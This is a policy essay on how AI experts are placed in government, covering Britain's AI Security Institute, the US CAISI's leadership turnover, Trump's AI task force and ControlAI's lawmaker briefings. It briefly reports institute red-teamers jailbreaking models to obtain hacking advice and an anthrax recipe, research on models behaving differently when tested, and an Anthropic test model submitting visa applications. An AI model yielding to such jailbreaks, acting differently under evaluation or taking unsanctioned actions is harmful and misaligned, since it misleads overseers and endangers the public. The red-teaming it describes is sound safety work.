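TechCongress, a comparable but older programme, places technologists only in Congress. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists the 15 members of its 16th cohort, who began in 2026. Six went to Republican offices or committee staffs, eight to Democratic ones and one to the House Appropriations Committee. Nine work on AI, including its effects on jobs, its energy demand and its use in national security. Others work on privacy, consumer protection or how Congress runs its meetings. None of the 15 descriptions mentions catastrophic risk.

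Open Philanthropy funded the fellow Politico found in Mike Rounds's office in 2023, while a technologist working there in 2026 came from TechCongress. Rounds evidently wants this kind of help and takes it from more than one source. That supports Horizon's claim that it is meeting a demand, but it also makes it harder to attribute what Rounds does about AI to either programme.

The two programmes attract different people, so comparing their alumni would not show which works better. A fairer test would compare Horizon's fellows with applicants it almost accepted. For example, Horizon could interview 54 good candidates for 27 places, choose among them by lottery and check five years later who was working on AI policy. The candidates who missed out would show roughly what the fellows would have done without the fellowship. If a lottery seems too harsh, Horizon could compare the people just above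 and just below its cut-off, which is less reliable but wouldn't deny anyone a place they had earned.

One year's group would be too small. If 90% of the fellows and 75% of the others were working in policy, the gap would be 15 percentage points, but the margin of error would be larger than the gap:

1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 27 + 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 27) ≈ 0.20, or 20 points

Four groups of that size would reduce the margin of error to about 10 points, small enough to detect the difference. Horizon has already placed about that many people, so if it kept its old shortlists, it could start now with the applicants it narrowly rejected in 2022.

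Testing the effect on policy is harder, but the matching process makes a comparison possible. Since most fellows get several offers, many offices that make an offer don't get a fellow. Outside reviewers could compare the bills, letters and hearing questions from these offices over the next two years with those from offices that did get a fellow, without knowing which were which. The comparison would need to account for fellows choosing their offices, and probably preferring those already working on AI. The reviewers could also record how much of the work concerned catastrophic risks and how much concerned present harms, which would test both Politico's charge and Horizon's reply.

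## How Britain's AI Security Institute hires outside normal civil service rules

Britain's AI Security Institute pays its specialists with public money, whereas a nonprofit funds Horizon's fellows in government. The institute tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. Its staff have come from OpenAI, Google, universities and the intelligence agencies, and it has hired some of them without the fair and open competition normally required for civil service jobs.

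### From taskforce to institute

In March 2023 a British government white paper mentioned the danger of AI destroying humanity only briefly, calling it high impact but low probability. That year Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. Sunak recalled that the pace of progress had surprised even them in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article reprinted in 2026 by The Star, a Malaysian newspaper.

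The government was already planning a £100 million taskforce, originally meant to give Britain powerful AI of its own. In June it put the technology investor Ian Hogarth in charge. He had warned in the Financial Times that companies were racing to build "God-like AI", and he shifted the taskforce's focus to safety. In November Sunak announced its successor, the AI Safety Institute, at an international summit at Bletchley Park. Labour ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

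Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur who advised the government on AI, played a key role in setting up the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Oliver Ilott, a civil servant, became its first director. Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI, helped build the research teams and became chief technology officer.

The institute has no end date, but no Act of Parliament protects it. It began as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and DSIT (2026) did not include it in its July list of agencies and public bodies. A prime minister can therefore move or shrink it without a new law. A week after the list was published, Andy Burnham broke up DSIT, as Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported. The institute survived, although at the end of November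 its website still listed it as part of DSIT, which no longer existed.

### The charge that effective altruists swayed Sunak

In October 2023, the campaign group The Citizens blamed big technology companies and effective altruists for the government's change of mind that year. It argued that they had together put distant catastrophes on the summit's agenda, and that the companies benefited because this drew attention away from harms they were already causing.

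The government's AI work had many connections to effective altruism. David Krueger, the AI professor who later questioned the field's insularity, joined the taskforce as a researcher after receiving $1 million from Open Philanthropy, and one of his doctoral students was advising DSIT on AI policy. Three of the four partner organisations the taskforce announced that September had funding from donors close to the movement. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative in preparing the summit, had told an effective altruism conference in June that people worried about AI should consider joining government or going there on secondment. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank that had pressed ministers on disaster planning, presented Sunak's AI advisers in Downing Street with a paper on regulating the most capable models.

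The government denied that the movement was influencing its AI policy, and said that Clifford was not part of its core. The connections are still good evidence that people who shared the movement's worries had access to decision-makers, but weaker evidence that Sunak would have acted differently without the movement. People from the same circle had been raising the same worries for years with little result. In 2021 the Lords committee on extreme risks did not take up Toby Ord's request for an AI unit of just three officials. In 2023 Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who calls himself an effective altruist, said he thought the world had simply "gotten worse" and doubted that the campaigners had become any better at persuading ministers.

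ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime, and three chief executives had told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in person that their products were improving faster than they had expected. Their testimony was not fully independent, since all three companies had ties to effective altruism. But Sunak would probably have paid attention to them whatever effective altruists had been saying.

The movement probably had more effect on what the government did next. A prime minister who wants to act within months needs ready-made proposals and people who can start soon, and this network had both. Two Labour prime ministers have since kept the institute, so its survival has not depended on Sunak or his advisers.

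The complaint that the dangers were far-off is now much less convincing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point to AI agents that have hacked governments and terrorists who have tried to turn language models into weapons. The complaint about the taskforce's membership has held up better. Mhairi Aitken, an AI ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, wanted the taskforce to give more weight to civil society and to the communities that AI affects. The institute now mainly studies cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and the manipulation of human behaviour, but it might have paid more attention to discrimination and privacy if the taskforce had had different members.

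### Class approvals

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act of 2010 generally requires fair and open competition for civil service jobs. A department advertises a post, lets anyone eligible apply, judges the candidates against the same criteria and appoints the best. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, polices this requirement. Under section 12 of the Act, it can allow exceptions if the needs of the civil service justify them or if they let the service take part in a government employment scheme.

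The institute asked for help with hiring in 2024. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the people the institute wanted were used to starting work about a week after they applied, so a company could have hired the best candidates before an ordinary civil service advert closed. DSIT argued that the team's task was urgent and that nobody elsewhere in government had the necessary skills.

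The Commission responded by piloting what it calls class approvals. It approves a type of appointment in advance, and the institute may then fill a limited number of those posts by exception, subject to conditions on the kind of role and how it selects people. Selection must include technical and behavioural interviews. The first approvals covered only a small number of recruits. The institute reported regularly on how it was using them, and once the Commission was satisfied, it expanded the pilot and raised DSIT's allowance for exceptions. It has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations. Kate Owen, the Commission's chief executive, said this did not mean "lowering standards".

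The Commission also publishes every exception it approves at Pay Band 2 and above. Pay Band 2 is the director grade, the second-lowest in the senior civil service, so most of the institute's researchers probably fall below it. Outsiders can see when a department hires a director by exception, but not how many engineers it hires the same way. The Commission could publish a yearly total of hires under each class approval, which would provide this information without naming junior staff.

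The AI Security Institute still assesses applicants formally when it hires under an exception to civil service rules. According to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, applicants for technical jobs send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests, such as a coding exercise at home, and have two to four interviews, including one with the institute's leaders. Applicants for other jobs skip most of the technical tests. Nobody has to give answers in the rigid format that civil service interviewers often expect, so someone who is very good at breaking a model's safeguards but bad at describing teamwork in 250 words has a fair chance.

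However, the usual rules protect people without contacts, which matters in a field as insular as AI safety. A regulator can confirm that recruits are competent by checking that they all passed a technical interview, but cannot tell whether someone who never heard about the job would have been better.

The institute can hire people from almost any country for technical roles and sponsor their visas, while other staff must meet the ordinary civil service nationality rules. But security clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. Someone who has just moved to Britain can start testing models but may have to wait to do the most sensitive work.

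The institute still recruits its director under the ordinary rules. It advertised the post in June 2026 as a fair and open competition, asking for a two-page CV and a statement of up to 750 words. By late August de Zoete had the job. Well-connected people can still win an open competition, and de Zoete was bound to be a strong candidate after helping to found the institute.

### What a public salary costs an AI researcher

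By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to its advert for a director, *Director AISI*. The Star gives a figure of roughly 100 employees, which appears to count only technical staff.

The Star also reports that the institute has £360 million in government backing, and compares this with the roughly $10 million its American counterpart will receive this year. The British figure appears to cover several years, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but the British institute is certainly the larger of the two.

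Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. Technical staff receive part of their pay as a "technical talent allowance" on top of a base salary. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base. The advertised range for the director was £100,000 to £162,500, so a well-paid engineer can earn more than a director at the bottom of the range.

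These are high salaries for the civil service, and the top rate is close to what Horizon offers its senior fellows. AI companies pay far more. The Star reports that many of the institute's staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars. Companies often pay much of such a package in shares over several years. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher gives up $4 million spread evenly over four years to spend two years at the institute on the top rate:

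cost of two years in government = 2 × ($1,000,000 − $195,000) = $1.61 million

To close a gap like that for 100 people, the government would have to pay them several times what it pays the officials who run departments. Instead, it offers early access to unreleased models, freedom to publish, and research that does not have to serve a product. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who joined after studying at Harvard, leads the team that attacks models' safeguards. A company would be less likely to give such a job to someone his age.

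Geoffrey Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming a research director at the institute. In *Why I joined AISI*, he argued that coordination between AI developers and the rest of society was important and had too few people working on it. Someone with that view may take a government job despite the low salary, and low pay would then select for people who worry about AI. The same may be true of Horizon's fellows.

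### Tours of duty

Some staff call their time at the institute a "tour of duty", a military term for a temporary posting. Researchers can more easily give up a million dollars a year for two years than for a whole career, and those who leave a company briefly can expect to return. The Commission also presents exceptions as a way to bring in specialist skills "for a fixed period", and this time limit makes it easier to justify skipping the normal competition.

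The drawback is that people leave just as they have learned how government works. A researcher who has spent two years testing a company's models knows which safeguards failed before and which of the company's explanations proved wrong. Some of that knowledge is written down, but the institute loses much of it when the researcher leaves. A replacement also has to build trust with the company and ministers.

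It is unclear how many researchers leave each year, but the institute's leadership has changed many times in little more than a year. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* describes the first change, in autumn 2025. Irving explained his departure in *Reflections on AISI*, on his site naml.us, and the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced Leung's change of role.

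| Leader | Post | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Oliver Ilott | Founding director | Promoted within DSIT, 2025 |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | Arrived from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, in 2025; returned in 2026 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist | Left in 2026 to start a research nonprofit in California |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | Became part-time vice-chair, autumn 2026 |

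De Zoete was the third person to run the institute in about twelve months. Irving left for family reasons, Leung stepped back because of personal circumstances, and Ilott and Beaumont moved to other government jobs, as officials often do, so fixed terms do not explain these changes.

Much of the leaders' knowledge is also still available. Irving promised to continue as an adviser, and Leung now advises the government's new AI Taskforce on security. The institute has put some of its methods into Inspect, a free software framework for testing models, which a new recruit can use on the first day. DSIT asked the director to commit to at least three years, though the contract did not require it. Asking the same of the people who lead each testing team might do more to preserve the institute's knowledge, since they know more of the details.

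### Shares in the companies under test

Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the taskforce would examine. He sold his stake after joining, a decision he called "expensive" but right. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023. When Hogarth spoke to the New York Times in 2026, its value could soon have reached $900 billion.

The sale dealt with the most obvious conflict of interest, but the government left Hogarth, the chair, partly in charge of policing himself. In October 2023 it said that he and DSIT were responsible for identifying and handling any interests that might conflict with his public duties. The Citizens asked why the statement mentioned nobody else. Paul Christiano, another taskforce member, had worked at OpenAI until 2021, and The Citizens could not tell whether he still had a financial interest in it. Clifford was on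 leave from an investment company whose backers included two founders of DeepMind.

The Citizens treated research funding in much the same way, objecting that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who advised the taskforce, had founded an institute that took about $10 million from Google. A grant to a large research institute gives its founder much less to gain from a lenient test than shares in the company would.

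The same questions apply to the researchers who now do the testing. Some came from OpenAI or Google and may own shares in their former employer. Others may hope to work for one of these companies after they leave the institute, and selling shares would not remove that incentive. According to The Star, the institute has found serious safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, so there is no obvious sign that its staff go easy on future employers. It could still strengthen confidence in its results by publishing its rules on shareholdings and on who may test whose models.

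### Influence without legal power

DSIT (2026) reported in July that the institute had examined more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers. Davies's team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT and obtain hacking advice. Another time, the team sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe for anthrax. Davies said the companies try to fix such problems and report back.

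Companies test their own models too, and would have found some of these gaps themselves. The best evidence that the institute adds something comes from its work on a model that few others could test. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld the model, called Mythos, from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Security experts around the world cited them.

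The institute's staff have also had easier access to the prime minister than most teams of 200 officials. Leung advised Keir Starmer on AI while still chief technology officer, and stayed on as adviser under Burnham until the end of September. Ilott now leads the AI Taskforce in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). In late November de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the chief strategy officer, wrote to Burnham directly, and Downing Street published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day.

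Access does not prove that anyone changed a policy, but Irving gives one example. Within days of arriving, he was commenting on the wording of the Seoul commitments, safety promises that AI companies made in 2024, to get the technical details right. He also found that government became less of an obstacle over time, because good results earned the institute more freedom. The Commission's decision to expand the class approvals followed the same pattern.

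Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, several of which had British help. Leung visited Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own centre the following year. The British example gave these governments tested methods and software to copy, though some would surely have set up such a body anyway as AI improved.

The institute's main weakness is that it has no regulatory power and cannot make a company hand over a model, even though Sunak said companies could not "mark their own homework". Developers also do not tell its researchers how they train their best systems. This makes it harder to study one of the institute's own research questions, whether models detect that they are being tested and behave differently, because testers who see only a model's answers have less evidence than the people who trained it.

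In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. The administration withdrew the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The institute lost its early access for 17 days and had no legal means of getting it back.

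Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on early access to models. They suggest that it set standards for the British companies that test AI and do more research on how to verify what developers and AI agents are doing. It could use its existing expertise for both, even when a developer refuses access. Legislation could also require companies to submit models before selling them in Britain. But if the US government told the same companies not to share their models abroad, they would have to disobey one government or delay their British launch, and a delay would hurt British customers more than the companies.

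## Leadership turnover at the US government's AI testing centre

The United States announced its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Like its British counterpart, it tests the most capable models with the voluntary cooperation of the companies that make them. It has since changed its name, and its leadership has changed much more abruptly than Britain's. In 2026 the Commerce Department dropped one director within days, White House officials reportedly told the unit to stop publishing its findings, and the next director resigned after three months.

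The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Companies use NIST's standards largely because they regard the agency as neutral, so who runs its AI tests also affects its reputation.

### Paul Christiano and the staff of NIST

The first dispute over an appointment came within months. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, wanted to appoint Paul Christiano, who had led safety research at OpenAI, founded a nonprofit research group and joined the British taskforce. In March 2024 VentureBeat, a technology news site, cited unnamed sources in reporting that NIST employees were close to revolt because she was rushing the appointment through. An opinion article in The Daily Beast repeated the report as one sign that "new age ideologues" were gaining control of American AI policy,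 and added that Christiano put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at about 50%.

Christiano's own published figures were different. In an online post in April 2023, he gave a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of AI becoming powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He gave a 46% chance, close to a coin flip, that humanity would have irreversibly damaged its future by then in some way, which need not involve extinction. Both numbers are still alarming, and a NIST scientist could reasonably wonder whether someone who held them would read an ambiguous test result as a sign of danger.

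In April 2024, the Commerce Department appointed Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Excluding everyone who expects severe harm from AI from such posts would also exclude many of the people who have thought hardest about how to detect it. Publishing the test methods is a good protection against bias, because other laboratories can then repeat the tests.

The Daily Beast's complaint was about influence as well as belief, and it linked Christiano to effective altruism and to RAND's part in Biden's order on AI. The wider campaign against effective altruism later used much the same argument. The article shows that appointees can attract this kind of suspicion before they have done any work, but it offers no evidence that Christiano's opinions had distorted a test.

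### The cuts that threatened the newest staff

Trump revoked Biden's order on AI in January 2025, but that did not abolish the institute. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, announced her departure in early February. Two weeks later, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees (Meyer 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*).

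The institute stood to lose far more than 15% of its own staff, because the administration was choosing employees who were still on probation, which typically lasts one year. An agency that replaces a tenth of its workforce annually has about a tenth on probation at any time, but the institute was only fifteen months old, and most of its staff had joined too recently to have finished probation. Choosing people by probation status, regardless of what they did, would therefore have removed a disproportionate share of one of the few federal teams that knew how to test advanced AI.

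Critics argued that this expertise would be hard to replace. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said the country would lose the "eyes and ears" it needed to spot AI that could contribute to nuclear or biological attacks. He thought the savings would be trivial. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, called the cuts "a gift to China". Kelly, who was not a neutral judge, had written that no other group in the federal government could match the institute's technical skill.

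Neither NIST nor the Commerce Department commented to Meyer. Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing three weeks earlier. The institute survived, so the worst of these fears did not come true, but it is unclear how many specialists left or decided not to apply.

### A new name and a narrower purpose

In June 2025 the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been justified on national security grounds, and said the centre would help American companies innovate while checking that their systems were secure. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, presents the renaming as a sign that the administration had embraced AI development.

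The centre's work changed less than its name did. It kept the relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic that it had formed under Biden, and continued to test models before their release. It also published unflattering assessments of Chinese models, which gave President Trump a reason to keep the centre even though he wanted fewer rules. In September 2025 it described security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and in May 2026 it assessed a newer DeepSeek model.

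The centre lost its director, and the new administration removed the word "safety" from its name, but it survived a hostile change of government as a unit inside a permanent agency. People who had spent the Biden years trying to build a federal body concerned with AI risk could take some comfort from that. The centre's worst year for leadership turnover came later, under the same president.

### Collin Burns's four days

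In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to direct the centre. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic and at OpenAI, where he studied how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The Washington Post, as cited by the government technology website MeriTalk, reported that he was asked to resign after the White House realised he had worked for the company.

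The department's own explanation was vaguer. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and told Mitchell that the department had decided to go in a different direction. A spokesman praised the new choice, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Neither is quoted as mentioning Anthropic. Mitchell describes Burns as still going through the hiring process when the department chose Fall, and her article corrects an earlier version that said Burns would leave the centre. That the department picked Burns and then replaced him is well documented, but whether he ever formally held the post is less certain, and the reported reason for replacing him comes from unnamed sources.

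The timing makes that reason easy to believe. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its AI without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk". An administration in that dispute would not have wanted to explain why a former Anthropic researcher was running its AI tests.

There was also a respectable argument for caution, because the centre's director oversees tests of Anthropic's models, which raises the same worries about shares and future jobs as at Britain's institute. Governments can require someone to sell shares, as Ian Hogarth did with his Anthropic stake, and leave decisions about a former employer to a deputy. Standing aside from Anthropic's tests would have limited Burns considerably, since the company is one of the leading developers, but his employment history was public and the department could have worked that out before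 choosing him.

Burns had also worked at OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, and nobody reported that as a problem. If the White House had been worried about conflicts of interest in general, both jobs should have counted against him. The more likely explanation is that the other employer had fallen out with the government.

Yet other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's products. Mitchell cites an Axios report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos, a model the company had withheld from the public.

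### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The Republican senator Ted Budd summarised how the new system would work in a letter to two White House officials (Budd, 2026). The Treasury secretary, the director of the NSA and the head of the government's cybersecurity agency would develop a secret process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. They would also decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director would then judge when it was appropriate to share the results with developers and researchers.

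The order let companies voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. An earlier draft had reportedly allowed 90 days. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect. It named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials responsible. In the reply Gizmodo quotes, the White House called AI policy "a whole-of-government effort" and neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. Budd's letter also refers only to "reports" of the instruction. The centre could apparently continue testing models and sharing its results inside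 government.

Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a water company's network would help people who wanted to do the same. But a testing body can publish how capable a model is and leave out the steps an attacker would need. Britain's institute had published its findings on Mythos in April.

Budd accepted the need to protect critical infrastructure and wanted the NSA involved. But he argued that public results help outside researchers and allow businesses to avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work alongside the NSA and publish "to the extent possible". He wrote as a supporter of the president's AI policy, which made the letter hard to dismiss as an attempt to revive Biden's policy.

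Members of Congress have another reason to want published results. If every assessment is secret, most members and their staff cannot tell whether models are becoming more dangerous or whether the administration is responding sensibly. The aides and fellows whom outside groups have placed in Congress also have less information to use. It is unclear whether the pause has ended.

### Chris Fall's resignation

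On 20 July Fall confirmed that he was resigning after three months, although his political background should have suited the administration. In June his department had told Anthropic to block foreign use of its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes Fall holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick discussed access to advanced models at a summit abroad.

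The Commerce Department also confirmed the resignation, and 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (2026) notes that nobody gave a reason. Possible factors include the publication halt and the difficulty of running a small unit while cabinet members argued over its subject, but both are guesses.

*Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as the centre's acting head. Raman was very new to government. He had been dean of engineering at Purdue University before NIST (2026) announced his confirmation on 6 July. The department said in July that it might name a permanent director within weeks. It does not appear to have done so by early December, which leaves Raman running both the centre and the rest of NIST.

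### When experience counts against a candidate

The administration has publicly explained few of these decisions, and most information about its motives comes from anonymous officials.

| Decision | Reason given on the record | Reason reported from unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| New name, June 2025 | Earlier policy had held innovators back | None needed |
| Burns replaced, April 2026 | The department chose a different direction | He had worked at Anthropic |
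| Publication paused, June 2026 | None | New models might help with cyberattacks or biological weapons |
| Fall's resignation, July 2026 | None | None |

The reasons also conflict. In 2025 Lutnick thought his predecessors had used national security as an excuse to hold AI companies back. A year later the administration was using national security to justify restricting Anthropic's exports and, if the Wall Street Journal's sources were right, keeping test results secret. Models had become much better at hacking in the meantime, so officials had grounds to change their minds. But if powerful models are dangerous enough to justify secrecy and export controls, the government also needs people who can measure the danger.

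People with technical expertise were leaving other offices too. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who came from Silicon Valley and designed much of Trump's AI policy, were stepping back or preparing to leave by June. Cairncross's head of policy, Thomas Lind, also planned to leave, which Axios described as a further loss of technical expertise. The shortage therefore went beyond one disputed appointment, and the removal of people with ties to the AI safety movement does not fully explain it.

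Very few companies build the most capable AI models, and people learn how those models behave and how developers test them mainly by working at one of these companies or closely with them. A government that rules out one leading company's staff loses a noticeable share of the candidates, and it can lose another share whenever it quarrels with a different company. Burns could not have known when he joined Anthropic which companies a future White House would dislike, and organisations that coach or fund specialists for government jobs can't know this either.

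The effect on people who never apply may be larger. After April 2026, a cautious researcher would have to consider that they might give up a company salary and be out of the government job within a week. That makes staying at the company, or advising the government from a university or think tank, more attractive.

Choosing people the government trusts politically only partly solves the problem. Fall left after three months, even though the White House had good reason to trust him. Outside groups could instead help fill the technical jobs below the director, which attract less attention, and recruit from universities and NIST's own laboratories as well as from AI companies. Technical staff with permanent jobs can keep the testing going while directors change, but they are vulnerable to job cuts until their probation ends, as the reported cuts of 2025 showed.

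Congress could give the unit itself more protection. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, has called for a law making CAISI a permanent part of NIST. This would stop a commerce secretary from quietly closing it, but it wouldn't stop a president from choosing a poor director or leaving the job empty. Congress could also require the centre to publish regular assessments with dangerous details removed.

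### A task force with 120 days

Trump turned to a different kind of body in October. After hosting AI executives at the White House and announcing a voluntary accord with them, he created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Trump uses "super intelligence" as his name for AI in general, so the title does not mean that the group deals only with machines far more capable than people. It has four leaders, listed in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026):

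- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who is the chair
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, head of the federal government's personnel office

They report to Trump and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. None of them is an AI researcher. Kupor came to government from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested heavily in AI companies, which suggests that industry ties alone don't disqualify someone.

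According to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026), Trump had not said what powers the group would have beyond coordinating the federal government's work on AI. But its leaders can use the powers of the offices they already hold. Ferguson's commission can investigate companies that deceive consumers, Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, and Kupor could make it easier for the government to hire technical staff.

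*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started the 120-day period. It therefore has until 12 February 2027 to produce answers on how the government should handle AI. The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) suggests that it must also prevent "overregulation", and that it therefore did not start out neutral about new rules.

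The leaders divided up some of the work. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Clayton and Cairncross would run a working group on the voluntary accord, which Trump has called "morally binding". Michael would build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks" (tricks that get past a model's safeguards). The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

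The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, so companies have no new legal duty to report anything. They might comply anyway, since the government buys their products and can restrict their exports.

### What senior officials can and cannot replace

*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes the task force's job as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". In June, according to Axios's unnamed sources, Cairncross thought Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. CAISI's director, several levels down in the Commerce Department, has no means of settling such a dispute, whereas Clayton can take it to the president's chief of staff.

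Testing, by contrast, requires someone to compare each new model a company releases with the previous one. That means running similar tests, knowing where the earlier tests misled people and persuading the company to grant access again. CAISI published its two rounds of work on DeepSeek more than seven months apart, which is longer than the task force's 120 days. Four officials with large departments or agencies to run can read such results but will not do the testing themselves.

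They have asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to report on the risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other technology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and "model control and accountability". The last seems to include some of the dangers that concerned Christiano, so a Republican president's official review now covers fears that critics treated as ideology in 2024. But the council is an advisory group, not a testing laboratory. Sacks joined it earlier in 2026, so it will be reviewing a field whose federal policy one of its own members helped to design. It could use CAISI's unpublished results if the centre's remaining staff have time to explain them.

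In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, says he thinks the AI industry can regulate itself effectively, but only by working with the government and others who have a stake in the outcome. If the task force closes in February, companies will still need to know whom to call when something goes wrong, so Michael's reporting system will need a permanent office to receive the warnings and staff who can understand them.

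By early December, 51 days into the 120, few results were public. On 23 November, Newsroom America listed a summary of the task force's recommendations on liability for cyberattacks. These may matter a good deal, since a company that has to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it, but they don't bind anyone until an agency, court or legislature adopts them. The science advisers' report was still to come.

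The task force's personnel had also changed. DiMolfetta reported on 20 November that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, would replace Cairncross (2026, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*). She needs the Senate's approval, so Clayton was to run the cyber office in the meantime (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). He would then be responsible for the intelligence agencies, the AI task force and national cyber policy at once, and would hold both posts meant to share the work on the accord.

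Clayton's group could still use its February deadline to strengthen CAISI. It could ask Congress for the law Obernolte wants, press the White House to let the centre publish again, and have Kupor's office find a faster way to hire specialists. It could also ask Lutnick to appoint a director. That requires no new law, and his department said in July that it might take a few weeks.

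## A campaign to brief British lawmakers one by one

A government can replace the head of a testing centre within days, but it cannot dismiss a campaign group such as ControlAI, a non-profit founded by Andrea Miotti. The group wants countries to prohibit superintelligence. Rather than place people in government, its staff write to British lawmakers, ask for a meeting, explain why they think AI could wipe out humanity and then ask each lawmaker to take a public position. Its backers include Jaan Tallinn, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. Tallinn's money also helped pay for the earlier cross-party group on future generations.

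### From a cold email to a signature

ControlAI began in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. Leticia García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, first looked for lawmakers who already cared about AI, which was slow. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, published in May 2025, she explained that writing to everyone worked better. Many people who ignored the first two emails answered a later one, and some thanked her for persisting. At the end of each meeting, she tried to ask which colleague might be interested next.

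A briefing lasts about 45 minutes, and two members of staff usually attend. García Martínez estimated that 80–85% of the lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for simple tasks. One person told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems.

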